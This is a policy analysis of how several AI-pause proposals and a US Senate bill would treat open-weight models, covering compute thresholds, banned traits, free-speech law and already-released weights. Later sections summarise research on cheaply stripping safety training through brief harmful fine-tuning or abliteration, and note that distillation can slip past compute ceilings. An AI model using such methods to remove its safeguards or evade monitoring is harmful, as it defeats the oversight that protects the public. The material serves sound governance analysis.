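Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so a ban based on abilities is harder to obey in advance than a compute cap. It is also harder to check, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. A model may fail at a hacking task on its own but succeed once someone gives it better tools.

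A trait ban has the advantage of addressing the danger directly. It doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, whereas MIRI's thresholds would have to keep falling. It would also cover a small model that had learned to hack by distillation from a large one, without needing Aguirre's method of adding up the compute of every ancestor model. A large model with none of the six traits would not be banned, though it might still count as advanced AI during the pause. Another Senate bill, from 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations but would allow a different definition if Congress approved one.

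This approach could ban even a narrow model. A biology model that can only design proteins might still help someone design a biological weapon, which would give it a banned trait. MIRI's agreement would let a developer train the same model without asking permission, as long as training took less than 10^22 FLOP.

Traits can also change after release. If a user adds 10^20 FLOP of fine-tuning to a published model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total rises by only 0.001%, so the model is about as close to a compute cap as before. But the same fine-tuning could give the model a banned trait, or reveal one that its safety training had hidden. The sponsors' summary of the ban on superintelligence also covers systems that people could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. Anyone can modify an open model, so its developer would have to judge what other people might turn it into.

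### Publishing, hosting and downloading weights

Publishing a model's weights would very probably count as deploying it externally. If the model had any of the six traits, publication would be illegal. If it had none but still counted as advanced, the developer would need the department's final approval first. Because the department couldn't reverse an approval once the weights were public, it would have good reason to be stricter with open models.

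A host such as Hugging Face possesses every model on its servers, but users upload too many modified versions for it to test them all. The recklessness standard would protect it from liability for a trait it had no reason to suspect, but not if it ignored a credible warning. Section 230, the law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, doesn't protect them from federal criminal charges. A cautious host might therefore remove any strong general-purpose model that lacked official approval.

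Someone who downloaded a model with a banned trait would possess it, even if they never ran it. In this respect the bill goes further than Aguirre's stricter liability rule, which leaves out end users, and ControlAI's briefs, which don't make possession an offence. The bill would also close the gap those briefs leave for foreign models. An American who downloaded a model with a banned trait could face charges even if the Chinese company that published it was beyond the reach of American prosecutors. The ban on funding might affect a foundation that paid a university to fine-tune the same model.

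It would be difficult to prosecute large numbers of individual downloaders. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that each person knew of a serious risk that the model had a banned trait. The police would also have to find the copies, many of them on private hard drives. The ban would most affect companies and universities, which have lawyers and have assets to protect.

### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

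Reason argues that the bill would criminalise AI that leading companies already use. Its best evidence is a September press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill bans systems with either ability.

The wording supports Reason's case on hacking, because even open models such as GLM-5.2 completed some of AISI's hacking tests. A developer might argue that this isn't the same as getting around real restrictions, but each new model weakens that argument.

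The case is less clear for automated research. The bill refers to automating or greatly accelerating "the process" of research and development, and companies have so far automated parts of it. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, cites figures from two companies. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. Narayanan replies that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process. He notes that Anthropic's chart shows 0% at the highest level of automation.

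That distinction could defeat a charge based on the word "automate", but a charge could still be based on "greatly accelerate". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If AI accounted for just over half of the increase, it alone made progress about 1.5 times as fast. A court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly", and companies would have to guess the answer in advance.

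The trait on deception could have the widest reach. Nearly any chatbot, even one small enough to run on a phone, can deceive people by writing a convincing scam email if a user asks for one. The ban would cover almost every open general-purpose model if read literally. Judges try to avoid reading criminal laws so broadly, so they might limit the trait to kinds of deception that "could lead to" superintelligence. They could also strike down the provision as too vague, because the Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what is forbidden.

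Reason's headline is therefore right about the leading companies, which test their models for these abilities and couldn't plausibly claim ignorance. The recklessness requirement gives the average user of a small open model real protection. It also gives developers a reason not to test, because one that tests its model carefully and finds a banned trait is easier to convict than one that never tested.

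Sanders and Casar don't appear to have answered Reason directly. Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI came two months before the article and concerned the pause, not the trait ban. They might accept the criticism, since they argue that today's models are already dangerous. But then it would matter little to those models that the pause is temporary, because they would still have banned traits even after the department wrote its rules and started approving systems.

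### Are weights a form of speech?

American courts have treated source code as speech because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

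Weights fit this reasoning less well. Nobody can learn the developer's ideas by reading the numbers in Kimi K3. They are more like a compiled program, which a machine can run but few people can read, and the Bernstein panel limited its decision to source code. But researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and publishing them lets others check and extend the results. A court could reasonably find that publishing weights deserves some protection.

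The government can restrict code even when it is protected as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but found that the law behind the order targeted what the program did. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used the same test in January 2025 when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

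A ban on publishing weights that is based on what a model can do when someone runs it resembles the ban in *Corley*. The government's interest would be much more important than protecting the film industry's profits, but the government would have to show that the danger was real and explain why it needed to ban all publication when more limited rules might be enough.

Many open models come from abroad. A company in Beijing generally has no First Amendment rights for what it publishes in China, but Americans have a right to receive information from other countries. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. If weights are speech, an American who wants to download Kimi K3 could rely on the same right.

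### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

Courts applying the First Amendment are especially reluctant to allow prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that such orders are almost always unconstitutional, but suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime. In 1971, the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified the restraint.

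The closest precedent involving dangerous technical information is a 1979 case. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that the act's secrecy rules applied even though Morland had never had access to classified documents.

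Judge Robert Warren, of the federal district court in Wisconsin, blocked the article. He accepted that it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide to building a bomb, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements. He considered the Pentagon Papers different because they were largely historical and no specific law had allowed the government to suppress them. He reasoned that nobody could undo the harm if he wrongly allowed publication.

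The order held for about six months. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November. The appeals court never ruled, so Warren's decision does not bind other judges.

Warren's reasoning would help a government that wanted to stop an open release. Published weights can't be recalled either, and Congress could pass a law specifically against publishing them, as it had for nuclear secrets. Weights are also more immediately useful than Morland's article, because someone who downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it, while a country that read the article still needed uranium or plutonium, factories and years of engineering to build a bomb.

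The case gives less reason to think a ban would work. Morland and the letter writer reached similar conclusions separately, and an order against Morland's magazine couldn't stop the letter from being published. A ban on publishing model weights would have the same problem, since a court could block one American developer while a Chinese company published a model of similar ability.

The bill's approval process would probably face a stronger challenge than its criminal penalties. If weights are speech, requiring developers to get permission before publishing them is a prior restraint, whereas a prosecution comes after publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required licensing bodies to decide quickly, allow prompt court review, and bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected. The Bernstein panel ruled against the encryption rules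 partly because they lacked these safeguards.

### Restrictions that could survive in court

*Governing AI R&D*, a 2025 legal analysis of restrictions on AI development, releases and research, identifies the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment as the three main grounds for challenging them. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers write it with those challenges in mind. The First Amendment would affect some restrictions much more than others, and the cases above suggest roughly the following prospects.

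| Restriction | How much speech it affects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip clusters or training runs | Little, because training is mostly conduct | Would probably survive |
| Penalties for publishing weights with a proven dangerous ability | Some | Could survive intermediate scrutiny |
| Official approval before any release of weights | Some, and in advance | Would need clear criteria, quick decisions and court review |
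| Bans on publishing research papers | A great deal | Would probably fail except in extreme cases |

On this ranking, MIRI's compute ceiling would be easier to defend in an American court than its ban on publishing research. Sanders and Casar's trait ban falls between the two. Its parts about weapons and hacking address recognisable dangers, and the government could support them with test results. A ban on publishing any model that can deceive people would be harder to defend, because it would cover many harmless releases.

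In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies when a law is ambiguous, which creates another difficulty for the proposed department. If the department decided that a certain benchmark score meant a model could "greatly accelerate" research, judges would decide for themselves whether that was what Congress meant. Clearer definitions would give the department firmer authority, which is another reason for Casar to define self-improvement in his narrower bill. The Fourteenth Amendment applies mainly to state laws, but the Fifth places similar requirements of fair treatment on the federal government.

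### The exemption in the 2025 export rule

The US government chose not to restrict published weights when it issued its first export control on model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Biden administration issued the framework in January 2025, in its last week in office. It required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better.

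The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption also followed American export law, which mostly does not restrict published information. The law makes exceptions, including for some encryption software and files for printing guns at home, so the department could have tried to add one for weights. But because anyone in the world can download a file from a public website, an export control on published weights would in practice have banned open release within the United States.

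The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In July the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models.

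## Which open models each plan would permit

The US bill has a compute threshold as well as its list of traits. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill's pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. After the pause, any company that built or sold such systems would need a charter from the new department. ControlAI would require a training licence at the same threshold, while MIRI's ban would start at 10^24 operations and Aguirre's at 10^27, so all four plans can be compared using one set of models.

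### Seven models under the four plans

The table shows whether each plan would let a developer train each model from scratch, and whether the developer could then publish the weights. A dagger marks an inference. Entries without a dagger are based on the plan's own text or, for the bill, on press reports and its sponsors' summaries.

The smallest model is a hypothetical chatbot with one billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. The scientific model is a new protein model as large as ESM3. The figure for Kimi K3 is a rough estimate. Its predecessor, Kimi K2, used about 32 billion of its trillion weights on each token. If Kimi K3 uses the same share, about 90 billion of its weights count in the rule of thumb. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and training it on 36 trillion, the number Alibaba used for Qwen3, would take about 1.9 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B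 is older, but its training compute is clearly above 10^25 FLOP.

| Model and training FLOP | ControlAI | MIRI (November) | Aguirre | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chatbot, 6 × 10^21 | Training free. Weights: yes† | Training free. Weights: yes† | Training free unless it has a banned trait. Weights: the same† |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 1.3 × 10^23 | Training free. Weights: yes† | Training needs American and Chinese approval. Weights: yes, unless inspectors object† | Training free. Weights: yes† | As above |
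| DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10^24 | Training free. Weights: yes† | Banned | Training free.† Weights: yes, perhaps with a safety case† | As above |
| gpt-oss-120B, 5 × 10^24 | Training free. Weights: yes† | Banned | Training free or registered.† Weights: probably with a safety case† | As above |
| Kimi K3, about 10^25† | Training probably licensed.† Weights: probably not† | Banned | Training registered or approved.† Weights: with a safety case, or not at all† | Training paused if the total reaches 10^25, then by charter. Weights: probably not† |
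| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Training licensed. Weights: probably not† | Banned | Training reported. Weights: yes, perhaps with a safety case† | Training paused, then by charter. Weights: only with approval and no banned trait† |
| Protein model, 1.07 × 10^24 | Training free. Weights: yes† | Banned without an exemption. Weights: on the terms of the exemption† | Training free. Weights: yes, perhaps with a safety case† | Training free unless it could help design weapons. Weights: the same† |

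The four plans deal far more with building models than with releasing them, so most of the training entries are stated in the plans, but nearly all of the publishing entries are inferred.

"Free" in ControlAI's column means that a model needs no training licence, but its developer would usually still need a data centre with a compute licence. An unlicensed cluster just under 10^17 FLOP/s, running at half its nominal speed, would train a model the size of Qwen3-0.6B in a month but would need almost two years for DeepSeek-V3. ControlAI's four prohibitions also apply to models of every size, so a regulator that read the ban on unbounded AI literally could stop the release of any of the chatbots.

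Aguirre's proposal would restrict Llama 3.1 405B less than Kimi K3, although Llama probably took two to five times as much compute to train. Llama resembles GPT-4, which Aguirre considers strong only in generality. Kimi K3 can also work through long tasks with little supervision, which would move it up one or two risk tiers. Kimi K3's developer might be unable to publish it at all, while Llama's developer might need only a safety case.

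For models below 10^25 operations, whether the US bill applies depends entirely on their traits. The trait on deception, if read literally, would cover every chatbot in the table. A narrower reading might exclude the first four, and the bill would then treat them much as ControlAI does.

### How well "no open general-purpose models" fits each plan

Of these plans, MIRI's agreement best fits the description "little or no room for open general-purpose models." Its ceiling on training compute is a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used and a fifth of what gpt-oss-120B used, and both models are already widely used. But with the two governments' approval, developers could still train new small general-purpose models, including ones with fewer than a billion weights, a size that accounts for most downloads on Hugging Face.

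ControlAI's licence requirement begins ten times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. It would probably rule out open general-purpose models above that threshold, though a regulator could make exceptions. Aguirre's cap is a hundred times higher again, and no model in the table comes near it. His safety tiers would prevent developers from publishing the most autonomous and skilled general-purpose models but would allow many others to be open. The US bill could rule out nearly all open general-purpose models or far fewer, depending on how courts read the six traits.

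The cost of reaching each limit suggests who it would affect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, reaching ControlAI's threshold would cost about $10 million and reaching Aguirre's cap about $1 billion. MIRI's ban would therefore affect start-ups and large university projects, while only a few of the world's richest companies could afford to exceed Aguirre's cap.

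These descriptions will soon be out of date. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and it thinks recent progress has been much faster. If this trend continues, a developer could eventually train a model as capable as today's Kimi K3 while staying under any of these thresholds.

### The case for a compute line

Compute is the only proposed measure that a regulator can know precisely before a model is trained, because the developer decides in advance how many weights the model will have and how much text to train it on. The model's abilities become clear only after training. A developer is also unlikely to pass a compute threshold by accident, but it could easily train a model that is better at hacking than it intended.

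MIRI took its list of reasons from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which was written as guidance on the EU's AI Act. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. Another reason on the list is that outsiders can check how much compute a developer used by monitoring its chips. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors find that it kept 2,000 H100s busy for 60 days. At half their nominal speed of 10^15 operations per second, those chips would have done about 5 × 10^24 operations, so the developer would have to account for the other 4 × 10^24.

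This argument is stronger for high thresholds than for low ones. MIRI acknowledges that 100,000 chips working on a training run of 10^26 FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24. It chose low thresholds anyway, because it cares more about avoiding a dangerous model than about easy enforcement. A run above the higher thresholds proposed by ControlAI and Aguirre would need a facility that is hard to conceal from inspectors.

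Scher and colleagues argue that a numerical cap also avoids disputes over what a description means. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The US bill would invite many such disputes, for instance over what it means to "greatly accelerate" research.

### Where compute and ability come apart

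A compute total says how large a training run was and only roughly how good the model is. Better data and methods can make a small model stronger than a large one. The research that developers use to plan big runs doesn't solve this problem. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, follows a simple law:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05).

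Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. That 11% improvement is useful to an engineer, but a regulator can't tell from it whether the model can break into a hospital's computers. Someone would first have to establish how loss relates to each real ability. MIRI adds that these scaling laws assume fixed methods and data quality, and both are improving quickly.

MIRI describes its ceiling as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement starts. Nobody would check a developer's methods below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that illicit research won't make such small runs dangerous. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. The analogy supports setting some limit early, but it helps less in choosing between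 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, a choice that would decide whether anyone could train another DeepSeek-V3.

Extra thinking at inference further weakens the link. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were assuming that capability comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. He pointed to signs that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Developers have since pursued both approaches. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights as Kimi K2, while Z.ai credited all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training.

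A limit on training compute does not count the computation a model uses to answer. A model that uses 30 billion weights on each token needs about 6 × 10^10 operations to produce one. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^13 operations, and one that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 6 × 10^15. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training total is the same in both cases. The user of an open model decides how much reasoning it does. MIRI's ceiling covers part of this gain because it counts the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. Scher and colleagues accept that a major advance in the use of inference would threaten their agreement. Only Aguirre would also cap inference, but his cap is on speed, so a user could still run a slower model for a week.

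Distillation creates another gap in MIRI's plan, because its definition of a training run covers only the process that adjusts a model's own weights. A developer could apparently have an existing model such as Kimi K3 write the training examples, spend 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a new model and stay below the ceiling. American and Chinese inspectors would see the data and could refuse the run, but the whitelist may include techniques that existed before the agreement, such as distillation. Aguirre closes the gap by adding the teacher's compute to the student's.

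ControlAI, Aguirre and the bill's sponsors would still allow most research that makes compute more productive, so a fixed compute threshold would limit capabilities less each year. Each of them adds a second limit, based on capability, generality or traits, and would need to rely on it more over time. The threshold would weaken less under MIRI's plan, which would also restrict that research.

### Lines drawn by capability, generality or trait

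A capability line limits how well a model may perform. ControlAI's remote-worker test and the US bill's main ban are both capability lines. Developers and regulators can test a model against such a line only after training, but they can do it before release.

That timing is a serious problem for preventing superintelligence, since a dangerous enough system might do harm while still in the laboratory. It is a smaller problem for deciding which weights to publish, because a trained model that hasn't left the developer's servers can still be tested, modified or deleted. A compute limit on training and a capability test before publication would therefore complement each other. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in late 2024, and they leaned towards a mixture of this kind. They generally agreed that regulators need several types of threshold,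 each for its own purpose, and that no single group should set them. They disagreed about the role of training compute, the number of thresholds and how to set them.

Capability tests also have weaknesses. It is difficult to draw out a model's full ability, and MIRI notes that laboratory results may not hold outside the laboratory and that few tests examine how a model interacts with other systems. For an open model, testers would also have to allow for what users might do to it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. A useful test is possible, but testers can't anticipate methods that nobody has invented yet.

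Generality is easier to judge in advance when a model's training data is narrow. A regulator can see from the data that a model will handle only protein sequences or weather maps. Language models are harder to judge, because even one trained to write software learns a good deal of English and general knowledge from the comments and manuals. The European Commission had to decide which models count as general-purpose under the AI Act, which places duties on their developers. Its 2025 guidelines rely partly on training compute. They presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

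A rule based on generality alone would also sometimes cover the wrong models. The small chatbot in the table is general-purpose but poor at nearly everything, while a narrow virology model could be much more dangerous. Of the four plans, Aguirre's uses generality most directly, and he combines it with autonomy and skill for this reason. MIRI uses it mainly to grant exceptions. None of the four would close a model just because it was general.

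Traits are narrower than overall capability, which should make them easier to test. AISI already runs hacking exercises, and a similar test could show whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. The difficult cases are traits that have no obvious test, such as the capacity to deceive, and traits that nearly every model has to some degree. As described so far, the bill's sponsors have not said what score makes a trait count.

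Sanders and Casar would have the new agency monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The developer of a closed model could use this process to make the model legal again. It would help the developer of an open model much less, because anyone could try to train a removed ability back in, and no current removal method reliably prevents this.

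Much would depend on whether a trait triggered a ban or a closer look. Stan calls one trait, a system's ability to change its own functions, a warning sign to watch for. But Reason reads the bill as banning such systems, and so did Casar, according to Roll Call. The traits would be a sensible list of things to test before a developer published its weights, but they are too vague to be grounds for a prison sentence, because a developer could not know in advance which models it may release.

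### How the line moves and who moves it

MIRI's plan has the most detailed procedure for changing its limits. The United States and China appoint the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term and can recall them. The Director-General proposes changes to the training thresholds, the limit on chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, and can make a change immediately if waiting would create a security risk. An immediate change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each council member has a veto.

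If the Director-General responded to a new training method by cutting the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, developers everywhere would have to comply at once. If China then objected, the old limit would return a month later, even if the United States and every other country wanted to keep the new one. The same veto makes it hard to raise a threshold, and the emergency power would be of little help because too strict a limit rarely creates a security risk.

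The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) leaves open a higher limit. It aims to prevent superintelligence, and it expects the dangerous level to be somewhat above the best models that existed before the agreement. It recommends staying below that frontier only because nobody knows how far above it the danger begins. If research restrictions held for some years and methods stopped improving, scientists might learn to predict what a training run of a given size would produce. The council could then permit larger open models with more confidence. MIRI notes that someone worried mainly about unemployment might instead want a threshold low enough that no new model ever surpassed the old ones.

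ControlAI would leave its thresholds to a board of experts attached to the national regulator. A country could then tighten its rules without the delay of negotiating with other governments, but a model could need a licence in Britain and none in the United States. Aguirre would let his international agency raise or lower the caps. Even if the caps stayed the same, a model that gained autonomy or skill would face stricter rules because it would move up a tier.

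In the United States, a threshold that Congress writes into law stays fixed until Congress amends it, unless the law lets an agency adjust it. The EU lets the Commission change the AI Act's 10^25 figure. A fixed figure would give open developers some certainty, but the bill's traits could undo that certainty. As researchers learned more about what "could lead to" superintelligence, prosecutors could, without any vote in Congress, apply those words to models that had seemed legal when their developers published them.

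## What the plans do about models already released

The limits compared so far apply mainly to models that nobody has trained yet. People who downloaded older models will still have them when a ban takes effect, including models trained with more compute than the ban would permit. MIRI's November 2025 agreement deals with this most explicitly. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so Scher and colleagues don't think governments can stop people from using those models, and they would limit further training of them instead.

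### MIRI's limit on retraining old models

The agreement sets this limit, the Strict Post-training Threshold, at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new models. It counts any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect as "post-training", even if the developer just trains it on more web text. Otherwise a company could take Llama 3.1 405B, call further training a new run, and ask for permission to add up to 10^24 FLOP. The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limit and definition.

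A fixed limit on extra training compute restricts large models far more than small ones. If Kimi K3 uses about 90 billion weights on each token, a limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 185 billion tokens of extra training, around 1% of its original compute. Llama 3.1 405B could be trained on about 41 billion more tokens, or 0.3% of its original compute. A model with one billion weights could be trained on nearly 17 trillion, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1, so its owner could practically retrain it from scratch.

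The wording would also let a university with American and Chinese approval use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model, but not 2 × 10^23 FLOP to improve an old one, however small. The notes say the limit is meant for older models, but the article itself bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Read literally, it would cap reinforcement learning on new, approved models too.

Retraining that takes between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP needs the same approval as a new model of that size, and anything smaller needs none. Sixteen H100s, the most that an owner may keep outside a monitored site, do about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s in MIRI's calculation. They would reach the limit in

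10^23 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 73 days.

The same cluster would need two years to reach the ceiling for new models, so the limit on old ones is ten times easier to break in secret. For the largest models, memory is a bigger obstacle than speed. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 1.28 terabytes of memory, less than half of what Kimi K3's weights take up at one byte each. Training a model takes several times more memory than running it.

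### How much compute modifications take

Removing safeguards takes very little compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), safety training took about ten hours on eight chips, and the harmful fine-tuning that followed took about three minutes. Abliteration may not count as training under MIRI's definition, because it edits the weights after a simple calculation instead of optimising them.

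Adding knowledge or skill takes more computing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. Fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of such material largely failed to teach them what they had missed. In early 2025, researchers fine-tuned an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked examples, and the resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored.

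Ordinary developers don't necessarily use much more. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a full account of the compute behind a small European model, whose post-training took about 4,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek's work on R1 was much larger. The company reported about 147,000 chip-hours for turning its V3 model into R1, which is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting during reinforcement learning, though. EngGPT2's developers got less than 10% of nominal speed in post-training, and at that rate DeepSeek's total would be about 5 × 10^22. (The rounded totals that Scher and colleagues give for V3 and R1 differ by 10^24, but a small error in either would change that difference a lot.)

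| Modification | FLOP | Under MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes of harmful fine-tuning | About 10^18 at most | No approval needed |
| Attempt to teach a filtered model about biological threats | 1.2 to 1.7 × 10^19 | No approval needed |
| Making s1 | 2.5 × 10^19 at most | No approval needed |
| All of EngGPT2's post-training | 3.6 × 10^20 | No approval needed |
| Distilling R1 into Meta's 70-billion-weight model | About 3 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
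| Turning DeepSeek-V3 into R1 | 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | Approval needed, or banned |

The distillation figure assumes that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens and that the model went through them twice. For the biological attack, the rule of thumb gives the lower figure. The higher figure uses the roughly 8.3 operations per weight and token that the researchers measured in their main training runs, which exceeds the rule of thumb partly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Even by the higher count, an attacker could use nearly 600 times as much computation on a more determined attempt without having to tell anyone.

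MIRI's rule would therefore cover large reinforcement-learning runs like the one behind R1, and probably upgrades like the one from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro. It would not cover the removal of safeguards or low-cost training to imitate a stronger model. This mostly fits the agreement's purpose, because a model that no longer refuses requests is more useful to a criminal but no closer to superintelligence. The rule would offer very little protection against biological weapons.

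Gomes finds the same gap in European law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the indicative threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 130 times MIRI's limit. A compute threshold low enough to cover safeguard removal would also cover nearly every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model.

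A limit on retraining also does not keep a model's abilities fixed. Users can improve an old model's results with better prompts, and Scher and colleagues exclude prompting from the training methods they would regulate because it leaves the weights unchanged. Users can also give the model better tools or more time to reason. When Alibaba released the model that s1 was built on in September 2024, nobody had published the method that would turn it into a reasoning model five months later.

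### Older models under the other three plans

ControlAI's briefs would require a training licence only for planned runs, so a finished model would not need one, and companies that built on it might not need an application licence either. The four prohibitions would still apply, and the board of experts could order a shutdown, though such an order would work mainly against companies that run an old model for customers. Miotti's 2023 treaty would ban the possession and use of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, which today would cover every copy of DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B.

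Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, set his training cap above the compute used for any model that existed when he wrote, so the cap wouldn't have made any of them illegal. It would also let developers train those models much further. Even if the original training counts toward the cap, as it does in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, developers could use another 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B before reaching it, nearly 10,000 times what MIRI would allow.

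Under Aguirre's liability rules, a company that went on hosting an autonomous, expert-level model after the law passed would be operating it, and so would be strictly liable for new harm. The original developer's liability would be less clear if it had published the model years earlier. American courts generally presume that a new law doesn't attach liability to past conduct unless the legislature clearly says so, and such a developer could no longer do anything to reduce the risk.

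The US bill would probably affect existing copies most directly. Reason describes the trait ban as forbidding anyone to possess a banned system, and Sanders and Casar mention no exception for older models in their summary. The Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, but someone who downloaded a model legally could be committing a new offence by keeping it after the ban began. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company, and the sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

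### Options for weights already in circulation

Governments have roughly five options for a model that people have already downloaded, and they could combine several of them.

| Option | Who supports it | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | MIRI, for the use of existing models | Confidence that the model isn't dangerous |
| Freeze modification | MIRI, above 10^23 FLOP | Monitoring of all but small chip clusters |
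| Remove it from hosting sites | Nobody here as a separate measure, but Aguirre's liability rules and the US bill would push hosts towards it | A way to recognise modified copies |
| Restrict the hardware that runs it | Aguirre, for large clusters; Gomes, through secure chips | New chips, and a plan for the old ones |
| Punish possession | The sponsors of the US bill, by trait; Miotti in 2023, by compute | Searches of private drives, and proof of what the owner knew |

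MIRI's reasons for leaving existing models in use are partly political, since a law that took away tools people already used every day would meet far more resistance. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects people and businesses to become dependent on AI, which would make any halt harder to accept, and argues that letting them keep what they have would reduce the cost of a halt. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, notes that companies barred from frontier research could still sell access to their existing models.

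Taking a model off hosting sites would be relatively cheap and would stop most casual users. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so the site would need another way to recognise fine-tuned and compressed versions. There are many of these. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models in 2025, according to Gomes, and Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands there whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards.

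Gomes objects that restrictions push people to act where no one can see what they are doing. The evidence includes a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using AI tools the organisation had prohibited. Breaking an office rule is much less serious than breaking a criminal law, so the survey probably overstates how many people would defy a ban on a model. But it suggests that a takedown would affect cautious users first.

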